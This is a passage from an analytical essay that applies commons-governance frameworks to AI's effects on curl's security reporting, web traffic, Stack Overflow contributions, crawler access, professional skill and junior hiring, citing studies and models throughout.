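Most of the favourable entries describe the maintainers, while most of the unfavourable ones describe the reporters. In Törbel and Valencia, the appropriators organised themselves. At curl, the reporters who draw on the maintainers' attention are largely strangers to one another, and the maintainers do the organising. The ten variables therefore point to success or failure depending on which group's organisation the analyst is assessing.

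The analyst also has to choose the resource. If it is the software itself, the users are the companies and households that run curl, the resource is no longer subtractable, and the main problem becomes provision. Neither choice is wrong, but two researchers who chose differently could disagree on nearly every row of the same table.

### Weak links between users and providers

The robustness framework of Anderies and colleagues handles provision better. They call a system robust if it keeps some desired feature despite outside shocks or changes in its parts. They distinguish the resource, its users, the shared infrastructure (which includes rules as well as canals and dikes), and the people who provide that infrastructure. Any link between these can fail, and they think researchers have most often neglected the one between users and providers.

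Anderies and colleagues use the example of irrigation in Taiwan. Farmers there paid fees to 17 irrigation associations, which looked after the local canals while the government built and ran the larger works. In 1993, with politicians competing for rural votes, the government agreed to pay the fees on the farmers' behalf. Farmers then became less willing to volunteer work or make voluntary payments, and they watched the canals less closely. Maintenance declined steeply and the cost of water went up. They conclude that a policy meant to help the farmers largely destroyed systems that had worked for a long time.

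Most companies that build curl into their products have never paid a fee for it, so there was none to cancel. Stenberg promised to keep supporting paying customers during the July pause, which might have prompted worried firms to sign a contract, but none did. He took this to mean that they weren't worried. It may also be that nobody at those firms had the job of noticing, and the Taiwanese canals make that explanation hard to dismiss. The October rule partly repairs the link, because a company's engineers can now see each minor flaw and help correct it. It is unclear how many of the 200 contributors work for such companies.

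Anderies and colleagues add that a small group can cope with familiar disturbances for generations and still fail when a new kind arrives, such as a road. Before AI, the work of writing security reports limited how many the curl project received. The project had not set that limit by a rule of its own, so its maintainers had nothing to enforce when the limit disappeared.

### Other projects under the same headings

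The surge in reports reached well beyond curl. Stenberg's newsletter of 26 June 2026 noted that the developers of wolfSSL, a library that encrypts internet connections, were also struggling with the volume and had released a version with many security fixes. Several other projects copied curl's July pause. Stenberg also sits on security teams that did not pause, and the reports they received hardly slowed.

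libxml2, a library that reads a common type of data file, changed its information rule more than a year before curl. In 2025 Nick Wellnhofer, who maintained it as an unpaid volunteer, announced that he would treat security flaws like any other bug, public at once and corrected when somebody had time. He was spending several hours a week on other people's security reports. His complaint was not specifically about AI. The rule resembles curl's, except that it made no exception for serious flaws. The positions differ much more, because curl has a team, and support contracts let some of its members work on it full-time. Anyone tempted to recommend public reporting because newcomers flocked to curl should first check whether a project has enough people to review what newcomers send.

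Gentoo, a volunteer-run version of the Linux operating system, adopted a choice rule instead. In April 2024 its council banned contributions made with the help of AI language tools, citing copyright, quality and ethics. Such a ban is simple to state, but a project can enforce it only if contributors are honest or reviewers can recognise AI work, and curl's failed question about AI use suggests that enforcement will be difficult. Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, curl now asks people to explain their findings briefly and in their own voice, whatever tools they used, and a reader can check whether they have done so.

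### Prediction, power and history

The frameworks did not predict any of this. A simple theory of payoffs would have predicted fewer reports once curl stopped paying for them. False reports did nearly vanish, but by May the total was running at twice the rate of 2025. An analyst who had fully applied the IAD framework in January would still have needed to know that AI systems were about to become good at finding real flaws. The frameworks are useful in a more modest way. They prompt the analyst to ask separately about rewards, secrecy and who may decide, which a general story about "AI slop" would lump together. They also make it clear that libxml2 and curl were in different situations even though they shared a rule.

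Critics have objected that the frameworks understate power and history. Craig Johnson complained in 2004 of a "poverty of history" in writing on common property, much of which was about how users could cooperate, with little about how some had come to own so much more than others. Floriane Clement proposed in 2010 that the IAD framework's outside conditions should also include the political and economic context and the ideas that make some policies seem natural.

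Defenders can reply that the frameworks already have categories for these factors. Position and aggregation rules cover who decides, and the SES framework lists the history of use among its second-tier variables. Anderies and colleagues discuss officials who tax users heavily without maintaining anything, and they note that whoever sets the agenda may be able to steer a vote to almost any result. This reply is fair, but having a category for history can lead the analyst to record it as one more fact about the case, when it may explain many of the others.

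curl gives the critics some support. Its maintainers have full authority over their own rules and very little over the firms on either side of them. They can leave Anthropic's scanning programme, and Stenberg has considered it, but he expects that other people with similar tools would then find and report the same flaws. They cannot make the companies that rely on curl pay for more staff either. Stenberg has written that he envies projects that once shipped a disastrous bug, because some of them received money afterwards and hired several full-time engineers. curl has had no such disaster.

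## The web and its contributors as a knowledge commons

Curl, encyclopaedia articles, news reports and answers to programming questions exist only because people wrote them, whereas a bay has fish in it whether or not anyone manages the fishery. Researchers call information or knowledge that a community produces, shares and governs together a "knowledge commons". Charlotte Hess and Elinor Ostrom set out the approach in a 2007 book, *Understanding Knowledge as a Commons*. According to *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026), they applied it to the labour of checking knowledge as well as to the systems that store it.

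In *Governing Knowledge Commons* (2014), the legal scholars Brett Frischmann, Michael Madison and Katherine Strandburg adapted the IAD framework to such cases. A researcher can describe the fish in a fishery before studying the rules, but this is harder with an encyclopaedia, because the rules on who may write, and what they may write, partly determine its content. Another reader may also correct a mistake, so keeping people out has a drawback that it doesn't have on a crowded pasture.

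Williams (2026), in *AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons*, draws on the legal scholar Yochai Benkler to explain how such resources come to exist. In what Benkler calls peer production, people choose their own tasks and add small pieces to a shared whole, with no manager or market price to direct them. Linux and Wikipedia grew this way, as has much of science. Such a community has to defend itself against defectors, who take its wealth for private gain, and incompetents, whose contributions do more harm than good. It therefore needs a way to accept or reject contributions, such as peer review.

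AI could weaken this arrangement through a feedback loop. People publish openly in return for readers, credit or help. When AI systems use their work to answer questions, fewer people visit the original sites. Some writers then stop publishing, others restrict access to their work, and machine-written text replaces some of what is lost. The evidence is much stronger for some of these steps than for others.

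### Fewer visits

In March 2025 the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, recorded 68,879 Google searches by 900 US adults. *terms.txt* (2026), a proposal for charging AI agents that read web pages, gives the results. When an AI summary appeared, people clicked an ordinary search result in 8 per cent of cases and a source cited in the summary in 1 per cent. They clicked an ordinary result in 15 per cent of cases when no summary appeared. Pew did not conclude that the summaries caused the difference. Google may show them mainly for questions with short answers, and Pew had to re-run the searches later to identify which had produced a summary.

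The estimated effect on Wikipedia is smaller. *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* (Southern, 2026) reports a University of Washington finding that Google's AI summaries reduced search referrals to the encyclopaedia by about 5 per cent. Google disputes the measure. The two results can both be right, because if one search in ten showed a summary, and the click rate on those searches fell from 15 to 8 per cent, total clicks would fall by about 5 per cent. The Wikimedia Foundation reported in October 2025 that human page views had fallen by roughly 8 per cent in a year.

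These losses are modest for a site of that size, but Wikipedia recruits its editors and donors from its readers, and bots account for most of its costliest traffic. *Wikipédia nourrit les IA, mais l'encyclopédie peut-elle survivre à leur appétit ?* (Claessens, 2026) describes the strategy that the foundation presented at Wikimania, the volunteers' annual conference, to keep chatbots from obscuring the encyclopaedia.

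### The fall of Stack Overflow

Stack Overflow, where programmers ask and answer questions, provides the best evidence on contributions. Asking for help there is itself a contribution, because the question and its answers stay online for the next person with the same problem. Cornelißen (2026) observes in *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* that when a programmer asks an AI system instead, the solution ends up in one person's chat history.

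Suppose a programmer would spend 20 minutes posting a question publicly and following it up, but an AI system answers it in one minute, saving the programmer 19 minutes. If the public answer would have saved 100 later readers five minutes each, they lose 500 minutes in total, unless their own AI systems can answer just as well. The loss therefore falls mainly on people whose problems are too new or too rare for AI systems to have learned about.

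Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024), in *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, measured ChatGPT's early effect by comparing weekly posts on Stack Overflow with those on four similar sites from January 2022 to May 2023. Two of the sites served programmers in Russia and China, where ChatGPT was not officially available, and two dealt with mathematics, which the first version of ChatGPT handled poorly. Six months after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, posting on Stack Overflow had fallen by about 25 per cent relative to the other sites. The fall was larger for the most widely used programming languages. Readers' votes on the posts hardly changed, so the decline was not limited to low-quality posts.

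Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, object that this comparison cannot separate the effect of ChatGPT from that of anything else that affected only Stack Overflow. They compared 26 Reddit communities that give practical advice, on law or personal finance for example, with 90 devoted to hobbies such as knitting. In the six months after ChatGPT's release, posts in the advice communities rose by 5.1 per cent relative to the hobby ones, and the data ruled out a fall of more than 3.4 per cent. AI-written posts increased too little to hide a fall of the size that earlier research had reported for Reddit.

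Ibrahim and Zaki then repeated the analysis for 66 dates before ChatGPT's release. They found apparent effects as large as the published ones, because different kinds of community had been growing or shrinking at different rates for years. For instance, posts in communities for idle curiosity fell by 18 per cent after the release, but those communities had already been shrinking at about that rate.

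The objection somewhat weakens the 25 per cent estimate, because Stack Overflow was already declining before ChatGPT. Cornelißen gives 207,169 new questions for March 2014, its best month, and 109,120 for November 2022, an average fall of about 7 per cent a year. Many users blame moderators who closed questions quickly and were harsh with beginners. Since then the number has fallen much faster than in any earlier trend, by an average of about 71 per cent a year, to 17,915 in December 2024 and 969 in September 2026. The Reddit result is a good reason not to assume that every community will decline similarly, though it covers a period when far fewer people used AI.

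The questions have also become harder. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, had an AI system grade 54,600 questions by difficulty. Over the three years after ChatGPT's release, basic questions fell from about a third of the total to under 7 per cent, while advanced ones rose from 15 to 54 per cent. Han and colleagues conclude that easy knowledge erodes first and complex knowledge persists. But the total was shrinking. If these shares held across the whole site, the number of advanced questions would have fallen from about 16,000 in November 2022 to about 2,200 in December 2025.

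The evidence is less clear on whether experts are leaving faster than beginners. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found similar declines for both in the first six months. The News International's *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (2026) describes a University of Auckland study of 24,304 Stack Overflow contributors, in which those with high reputations withdrew at an accelerating rate. On a sister site for Ethereum blockchain developers, experts left too early for AI to be the cause. *What Ethereum Developers Ask For, and Whether They Get It* (2026) reports that users with the highest reputations wrote 53.5 per cent of accepted answers in 2020 and 10.9 per cent in 2022. The number of questions on the site fell later, from 8,316 in 2022 to 873 in 2025.

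Stack Overflow's managers reject claims that the site is dead. Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026) quotes their argument that critics confuse a change in how people reach knowledge with the loss of that knowledge. Developers still benefit from old answers when an AI system trained on them passes the content on. This is a fair point about existing answers, but it does not apply to a programming tool released in 2026, about which hardly anyone has posted a question.

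### A model of the whole loop

Nettasinghe and Zhao (2026), in *Dynamics of Human-AI Collective Knowledge on the Web*, put several of these links into one mathematical model. It follows five quantities over time: the size of an online archive (K), its quality (q), the skill of AI models (θ), the skill of people (H) and the number of queries people put to AI systems (Q). The archive grows or shrinks according to

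change in K = α_H × H + α_A × Q × g − δ × K

People add material to the archive in proportion to their skill, with coefficient α_H. AI systems add it in proportion to the number of queries, with coefficient α_A, but moderators admit only a share g of the AI material, and g rises with its accuracy. Each month, a fraction δ of the archive goes out of date or disappears.

The other four equations connect the archive to the people and machines that learn from it. New material shifts the archive's quality towards its own. AI models improve with a larger and better archive and with user feedback. People learn from the archive and from AI answers, and they send more queries when their skill falls. Nettasinghe and Zhao ran nine scenarios.

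| Scenario | Settings | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | No AI text, and people learn only from the archive | Slow growth in size, quality and human skill |
| Healthy growth | People write most of the text and learn mostly from the archive | Faster growth, with slightly lower quality |
| Stricter moderation | As above, but with a higher accuracy threshold for AI text | Better quality and AI skill, but a smaller archive |
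| Inverted flow | AI systems write most of the text | Quality and AI skill fall, and human skill stalls |
| Inverted learning | People learn more from AI answers than from the archive | Human skill, quality and AI skill stall |
| Both inversions | AI systems dominate both writing and teaching | Quality and both kinds of skill fall while queries soar |
| Milder inversions, strict moderation | AI systems contribute only slightly more than people | Quality levels off and both kinds of skill improve |
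| Both inversions, strong user feedback | AI models learn mainly from their users | AI skill rises while quality drifts down |
| Both inversions, lax moderation | Users also react sharply to any loss of skill | Repeated booms and slumps |

The worst outcome therefore requires both that AI systems supply most of the new text and that people rely on AI answers more than on the archive. As people's skills weaken, they then query AI systems more, which adds more poor text, and both people and models learn less from it.

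Nettasinghe and Zhao present strict moderation as a way to prevent this collapse, but their simulation doesn't isolate its effect. α_A is ten times α_H in the collapse scenario but only 1.2 times α_H in the strict moderation scenario, so some of the improvement may come from the milder mix. The model also sets the accuracy of AI answers to the archive's quality multiplied by a number below one, so AI text can never raise the archive's average quality. Yet Williams, a critic of the AI industry, credits AI with cutting-edge mathematical results that people can add to the commons, a possibility the model excludes.

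A more important limitation for commons research is that people in the model never decide whether to publish. Nettasinghe and Zhao fix α_H in advance, so a writer who loses readers carries on as before. Their simulations therefore show what happens once contributions have fallen, but not why they fall. By contrast, the economists Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar let people choose their effort in a related model of expertise.

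Nettasinghe and Zhao also fitted the first equation to Wikipedia, for the 33 months before ChatGPT's release and the 33 months after. The human coefficient fell from 0.70 to 0.22, and the AI coefficient rose from almost zero to 0.96. However, the researchers used Wikipedia page views as a proxy for queries to AI systems. People who open a Wikipedia page often haven't asked an AI system anything, so the fit is weak evidence that AI systems wrote the new articles.

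One part of the loop is model collapse, the decline that can follow when developers train AI models on the output of earlier models. Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated it in *Nature* in 2024 by training a series of models, each on text from the one before. Rare material tends to disappear first. If one page in 1,000 covers a topic and the next model learns from 1,000 pages picked at random, there is a 37 per cent chance that none of them covers it, in which case later models have nothing to recover it from.

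Gerstgrasser and colleagues, also in 2024, showed that the result depends on discarding the old data. In the simple statistical model they analysed, error grows with every generation if new machine-made data replaces the old. If developers add it to the original data instead, error never exceeds about 1.6 times its initial value. Developers can keep old web pages, so accumulation is the more realistic case and a general collapse of AI models looks unlikely, although old pages cannot make up for new ones that nobody wrote.

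Some AI text already appears under human names. Stack Overflow banned AI-written answers soon after ChatGPT's release. Yet *Where Language-Model Vocabulary Rose on Stack Exchange* (2026) finds that typical AI wording became more common on sites where people discuss code, and traces part of the rise to contributors who had posted regularly before ChatGPT's release.

### Locked pages

Writers who object to AI use of their work can withhold it. Most websites have a robots.txt file, which lists the pages that bots are asked not to visit. *terms.txt* cites a study of the collections of web text that developers use to train models. The study found that almost no sites in these collections restricted AI crawlers in April 2023. A year later, restrictions covered more than 5 per cent of the text, and more than a quarter of the text from the most actively maintained sites, which are the most likely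 to contain something new.

Robots.txt cannot block bots, and research on whether they obey it is mixed. *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025) describes a small test in which seven AI bots visited a site. The operators of six had promised that their bots would obey the file, and those bots did. The seventh bot ignored it, and its operator, TikTok's owner ByteDance, had made no such promise. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) cites one study that found major AI crawlers generally compliant and another that found only moderate compliance, partly because some bots disguise themselves.

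Macpherson and Tumadóttir cite a much worse figure from TollBit, a company that helps publishers charge AI firms, which found that 30 per cent of all scrapes violate robots.txt. TollBit has a commercial interest in the problem, but the two figures also measure different things. A bot that obeys the file and stays away adds no scrapes to the count, while one that ignores it may add millions. A few persistent offenders could therefore produce the 30 per cent even if most companies complied, though that compliance would be little comfort to a publisher whose pages the offenders copy.

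### Tragedy or enclosure

Williams thinks Hardin's story of users who ruin a resource because nobody stops them is the wrong one for AI. English villagers lost their commons to enclosure, not overgrazing. Between roughly 1600 and 1800, mostly wealthy landowners took the land into private ownership and surrounded it with hedges and ditches, and many villagers lost the rights they lived on. Williams argues that AI makes a similar seizure of knowledge possible for the first time, because a company can now turn nearly everything people have written into a product. He also blames AI for a flood of poor submissions that wears down the volunteers and reviewers who maintain the commons.

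Williams admits that the comparison is imperfect, because a web page remains open after a company trains a model on it, whereas a landowner's hedge kept the villagers' cows out. He also acknowledges that life on the old commons was desperately poor, that some communities agreed to enclosure, and that it sometimes brought the promised gains. He still sides with the historians who judged enclosure to be theft.

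Macpherson and Tumadóttir describe two kinds of enclosure. AI companies practise extractive enclosure when they treat shared knowledge as free raw material and sign exclusive contracts for the best of it. Publishers respond with defensive enclosure, through blocking, lawsuits and restrictive licences. Werdmuller (2026), in *To protect the web, we need to renegotiate its value*, accepts their account but points out that blocking is completely rational for each publisher. As with Hardin's herders, each publisher acts in its own interest, and all share the loss, which here is a less open web.

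The tragedy of the commons therefore explains some of what enclosure theorists describe. It also fits Stack Overflow better than enclosure does, because the public answers there stayed open, but people stopped adding to them as each programmer took the faster answer from AI.

The same site also illustrates enclosure. Any company could learn from programmers' public discussion of a faulty answer, but when programmers now tell an AI system that its answer failed, the system's owner keeps that information, as del Rio-Chanona and colleagues warned. This might matter because, in Nettasinghe and Zhao's scenario with strong user feedback, AI models keep improving while the public archive gets worse. The company with the most users would then need the open web least.

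The remedy depends on whether the problem is a shortage of contributions or private control. Paying for new writing makes sense for a shortage, but under private control it may only give the same companies more material.

### Attempted bargains

The simplest proposals let a website state its terms in machine-readable form. A site can use robots.txt to refuse a crawler's visit, but the file was never meant to set a price or conditions. Publishers can also use a "noai" tag or a protocol for reserving rights over text and data mining, but Macpherson and Tumadóttir report that these newer signals appear to have minimal uptake. Creative Commons, the non-profit organisation that Tumadóttir heads, announced "CC signals" in June 2025. These let the holder of a collection ask AI developers for credit, for money or other support, or for openness in return. They rely largely on shared norms, which work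 best among companies that already care about their reputation.

*terms.txt* reports that Cloudflare, a company that protects websites and carries much of their traffic, says small sites must choose between allowing AI training and becoming harder to find.

In 2025 Cloudflare introduced pay-per-crawl, which lets a site charge bots for each page. In *We're Walling Off The Open Internet To Stop AI* (2025), Techdirt doubts that most writers would earn much from it. Techdirt has published more than 80,000 articles, but AI developers train on billions of items. If developers paid a hypothetical billion dollars a year, divided equally among ten billion pages, Techdirt's articles would earn 8,000 dollars. Large publishers can negotiate for more, which is one reason to expect paid crawling to favour them.

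Cloudflare has also tried to show who breaks the rules. It registered new web addresses, barred bots from them in robots.txt, and then asked Perplexity, an AI search company, about them. When Perplexity answered in detail, Cloudflare accused it of evading the ban. Techdirt replied that an AI system fetching a page to answer a user's question is more like a browser than a crawler gathering training data. The distinction is reasonable, and it makes any bargain harder to write. A person who delegates reading to an AI system is still a reader of sorts, even if the writer gets no credit or traffic.

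Under a collective licence, one organisation would license many people's work at once and share out the fees, so small writers would not have to negotiate for themselves. Techdirt objects that such organisations have a long record of corruption. The largest payment so far came from a lawsuit over books, which Anthropic agreed to settle for about 1.5 billion dollars. The judge had found that training on books was fair use, which needs no permission, but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. The case therefore gives AI companies a reason to obtain books lawfully, but not to pay everyone whose work they train on. Macpherson and Tumadóttir also accept that training is fair use. According to Werdmuller, they want to protect scraping by researchers and journalists and to change the web's economic terms so that publishers have less reason to close off access, but they have yet to work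 out how.

By late 2026, most of the established bargains were deals between large companies. Google licensed Reddit's content in 2024, and OpenAI formed a partnership with Stack Overflow the same year. The partnership did not stop the fall in questions on Stack Overflow. Programmers had posted there to get help, and the deal gave them no new reason to ask in public.

Stack Overflow is testing a service, Stack Overflow for Agents, that is meant to replace the missing contributions. AI systems can use it to publish what they have learned and check one another's solutions, so a fix that one programmer's agent finds could again help strangers. People will still have to catch wrong answers that the agents agree on, and the site has far fewer active programmers to do that than in 2022.

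## Human expertise as a shared stock

Stack Overflow lost questions because programmers found answers privately elsewhere. Professionals' unwritten knowledge could decline for the same reason. A doctor who works through a difficult case helps the patient and learns a little more about the disease, and colleagues and students later pick up some of that knowledge. If an AI system solves the case instead, the patient may do just as well, but the doctor learns less and has less to pass on.

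### A model of knowledge collapse

Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) model this worry mathematically in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*. They separate general knowledge, such as how diseases work, from context-specific knowledge, such as one patient's symptoms. Effort gives the learner a private signal about the case at hand and adds a small public signal to the community's general knowledge. Each person's public signal is too small to affect that person, so people consider only the private signal when deciding how hard to work. General knowledge in this model is therefore a public good that people undersupply.

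In each period, everyone has to estimate two quantities, one general and one specific to their own case. The model measures knowledge as precision, which is one divided by the variance of the error, so high precision means small errors. G(p) is the chance that an estimate with precision p lands within one unit of the truth. It is 68 per cent when p is 1, 84 per cent when p is 2, and 95 per cent when p is 4. A person who puts in effort e can expect, on top of what complete ignorance would bring,

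payoff = a × G(X) + b × G(X) × G(Y) − e^α/α

X is the precision of the community's general knowledge, and Y is the precision of the person's knowledge of their own case. Getting only the general estimate right is worth a, getting both right is worth a further b, and a and b add up to 1. The last term is the burden of effort, and α, which is greater than 1, sets how steeply that burden rises. Y is worth nothing by itself. For example, a doctor who sees every symptom but misunderstands the disease still cannot treat it.

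Y has three sources: what the person would know anyway, what their own effort adds, and what AI advice adds. Suppose a person's effort would raise Y from 1 to 2, increasing the chance of reading the case correctly from 68 to 84 per cent. If an AI system has already added three units, the same effort raises the chance only from 95 to 97 per cent, and the person has little reason to make it. General knowledge gives the person more reason to make the effort, because the formula multiplies G(Y) by G(X), so a correct reading of the case is worth more to someone who also understands the subject.

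The stock of general knowledge changes from one period to the next according to

1/X(t+1) = 1/(X(t) + λE(t)) + Σ²

X(t) is the stock in period t, E(t) is the whole community's effort, and λ is the public precision that each unit of effort adds. Σ² is the variance of the change in the world between periods, which makes old knowledge less accurate, for example when new diseases appear or markets adopt new instruments. If Σ² is 0.02, a community with a stock of 10 has to add 2.5 units of precision per period to stay level. The addition raises the stock to 12.5, so 1/X falls to 0.08, and adding 0.02 returns it to 0.10, which is a stock of 10. If the community learns nothing new, 1/X rises by 0.02 each period, reaching 0.20 after five periods, and the stock falls by half to 5.

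| Stock of general knowledge | New precision needed each period to maintain it | Chance of getting the general estimate right | Periods to fall this far from 10 with no new learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.5 | 99.8% | 0 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 97.5% | 5 |
| 1 | 0.02 | 68% | 45 |
| 0.1 | 0.0002 | 25% | 495 |

With these numbers, a community could lose half its stock and hardly notice, because people would still get the general estimate right 97.5 per cent of the time. A small stock also needs far less upkeep than a large one, so a decline might stop by itself. Whether it does depends on the elasticity of effort, which measures how sharply people cut their effort to learn when the return to that effort falls. With an elasticity of 4, a 1 per cent fall in the return reduces effort by about 4 per cent.

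When the stock is close to zero, halving it cuts the upkeep it needs to a quarter. If the elasticity is 2, people respond by halving their effort, which is still more than enough, and the stock recovers. If it is 6, they cut their effort to an eighth, and the stock keeps shrinking. The threshold is 4, and above it the community can end up in what Acemoglu and colleagues call knowledge collapse, where general knowledge has vanished, nobody tries to learn, and nobody knows enough to use AI advice on individual cases, even though that advice is as accurate as before.

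When the elasticity is above 4, the outcome also depends on the accuracy of AI advice. If accuracy is below a critical level, a community that starts with general knowledge above a tipping point keeps a high stock, while the stock of one that starts below it falls to zero. More accurate AI raises the tipping point. Once accuracy passes the critical level, every community's stock falls to zero, however much it knew at the start. When the elasticity is below 4, there is no such collapse, but more accurate AI still lowers the stock.

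In the model, each generation makes itself better off by using AI, given the knowledge it inherits, but leaves less knowledge to the next. Early improvements in the accuracy of AI advice can be worth that loss. Later ones add little to advice that is already good, while each further loss of general knowledge does more harm because less remains. Long-run welfare therefore peaks at an intermediate level of accuracy and falls as accuracy increases further.

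A regulator could therefore have random noise added to AI advice, so that people have a reason to learn again. Where the stock has fallen too far, Acemoglu and colleagues would suspend the advice until the stock recovers, then cap its accuracy at the best long-run level. Suspension works only if the community still knows enough to rebuild the stock without AI. The margin for error could also be small. In a very large community that pools its knowledge well, the best accuracy approaches 1/α times the accuracy that causes collapse. The trap exists only when α is below 1.25, so the best accuracy is then more than 80 per cent of the level that causes collapse. Nobody has measured either level.

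In *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, Kallel and El Louadi (2026) add that no developer has an incentive to make its own product worse and that governments could hardly verify a cap across borders. They think limits within particular professions are more realistic, since several professions already regulate how their members give advice.

The other remedy is to pool human knowledge better, which raises welfare at any given accuracy of AI advice as long as the high-knowledge outcome exists. *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), the MIT Stone Center's summary of the research, mentions public forums, professional networks and open repositories as ways to do this. It also notes that mandatory training makes learning "sticky", so people in professions that require it do not stop learning as soon as AI gives good advice.

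### Firms that stop training beginners

The model does not include employers, although most professionals learn on the job and employers decide whether those jobs exist. Lovett (2026) starts from that decision in *The Tragedy of the Cognitive Commons*, arguing that a firm that cuts a junior post keeps all the savings, while every firm that hires from the profession shares the loss of a future expert.

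Suppose a trainee costs a firm 60 a year and does work worth 65. The firm hires the trainee for the work, gains 5, and incidentally produces an expert. If an AI system can do the same work for 5, the firm would gain another 55 by dropping the trainee. Suppose also that the missing expert will eventually cost the profession 200, spread evenly over 100 firms. The firm's own share is 2, so it drops the trainee. If all 100 firms do the same, each gains 55 but loses 200, because it bears a cost of 2 for each of the 100 missing experts.

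Long before AI, firms risked losing trainees to rivals, but they trained people anyway because they needed somebody to do the junior work. Lovett calls this need "the hidden governance mechanism" of professional expertise. Nobody had designed this mechanism, the way the villagers of Törbel designed their rules, so no one was responsible for replacing it when AI removed the need. The curl project lost a similar protection when AI made security reports easy to write.

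The result is a failure of provision, like a silted canal, though Lovett compares it to overgrazing. The consequences come late because firms that want an experienced person today can hire someone whom another firm trained five to twenty years ago. Lovett expects that if firms began cutting junior posts in 2023, the shortage of experienced people will appear between 2030 and 2045. Until then, each firm can reasonably believe that the labour market will supply the people it needs.

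Beginners who do get hired may also learn less. They can produce good work with AI before they understand the work, and Lovett argues that they skip the struggle that develops judgement. This matters for AI oversight because it takes an expert to spot an answer that is plausible but wrong. Lovett calls this dependence on expertise the "Validation Tether". In an experiment by Vicente and Matute that Lovett cites, 80.7 per cent of participants noticed errors in an AI system's recommendations, yet participants kept following the recommendations. Lovett attributes this partly to a lack of deep knowledge and partly to deference. If deference was the main cause, more training in the subject might not help much.

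Lovett expects some occupations to be much more vulnerable than others, depending on five factors:

1. how far AI can do the tasks on which beginners learn;
2. how strictly regulators require supervised human practice;
3. how quickly and visibly mistakes lead to disaster;
4. how strong the professional association is;
5. how easily firms can divide the work into separate tasks.

On this basis, software engineering, financial analysis and legal research are more exposed than medicine. Nursing and the building trades are even less exposed, because beginners in those fields learn mainly through physical practice.

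Lovett describes the depletion of a whole profession as a prediction, "not an observed outcome", and says the pool of experts remains healthy in most fields. The available evidence concerns two earlier steps: whether firms hire fewer beginners, and whether people who work with AI lose skill or fail to gain it.

### Are firms hiring fewer beginners?

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used American payroll records from the company ADP in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, an update of a study they first released in August 2025. The records cover between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month at firms the researchers could follow from January 2021 to June 2026. The researchers ranked occupations by how much of the work a language model could do or help with.

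From ChatGPT's release in November 2022 to June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 per cent in the rest. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest. In July 2025 the shortfall was 15 per cent. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

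Two details fit Lovett's account. Firms mostly hired fewer young people instead of dismissing more of them, and the declines are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a summary of the new results, adds that young people lost ground in occupations that depend on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures, while experienced workers gained ground where the work depends on knowledge acquired through practice. Firms seem to want more workers with this practical knowledge while hiring fewer of the young people who might acquire it.

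The researchers do not claim that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when they account for education, and some of the trends began before ChatGPT. It is also larger in the ADP records than in national surveys, which contain relatively fewer big firms and exposed occupations. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also finds a relative decline in public survey data, but its size depends on the measure used. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) reports that a study by Tucker found less hiring of young people in exposed industries immediately after ChatGPT's release, though after adjustment some of that trend may also predate the release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study in which highly exposed firms in Britain slowed their hiring, particularly for junior positions.

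In Denmark, by contrast, Humlum and Vestergaard's *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* found no effect of AI chatbots on earnings or recorded hours two years after ChatGPT's release, with estimates precise enough to rule out effects larger than 2 per cent. The first version of the study linked surveys of 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations to official employment records. The updated abstract of *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* reports the same null result for early-career jobs and for people who use AI intensively. The work did change, as employers created new tasks such as checking AI output.

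The Danish and American results conflict less than they seem to. The Danish estimates stop at about the end of 2024, and the American gap has widened since. Comparing people who have jobs also misses those whom firms never hired, although the Danish researchers' separate estimates for whole workplaces partly address that problem.

Norwegian SciTech News' *AI is not displacing young job seekers yet* (2026) describes a Norwegian study that is harder to reconcile with the American figures. It covered the same age group, 22 to 25, and compared occupations more and less exposed to AI before and after ChatGPT's release. In 2025, 35 per cent of Norwegian workers used generative AI at work, the highest share in Europe, so an effect of AI use alone should have been visible there early. The American decline may have other causes, or it may depend on how easily employers can cut back on beginners. Lovett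 leaves open whether apprenticeships and regulated labour markets would protect a profession.

### Skill after the AI is switched off

The most widely cited evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, reviews a study by Budzyń and colleagues of four Polish centres that began using AI in late 2021 to mark suspicious spots on the screen. The study included only examinations done without AI, 795 in the three months before the system was introduced and 648 in the three months after. The 19 doctors, who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of examinations before and 22.4 per cent after.

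A fall of six percentage points in three months is large for such experienced doctors. Zhou points out that the patients in the two periods differed, and that adjusting for known differences may not remove all the bias. The study also did not report how long doctors spent looking, which strongly affects how much they find. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed, so if the doctors became less careful, they seem to have missed mainly smaller growths.

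A Norwegian trial published in June 2026 did not find the same effect. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

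| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

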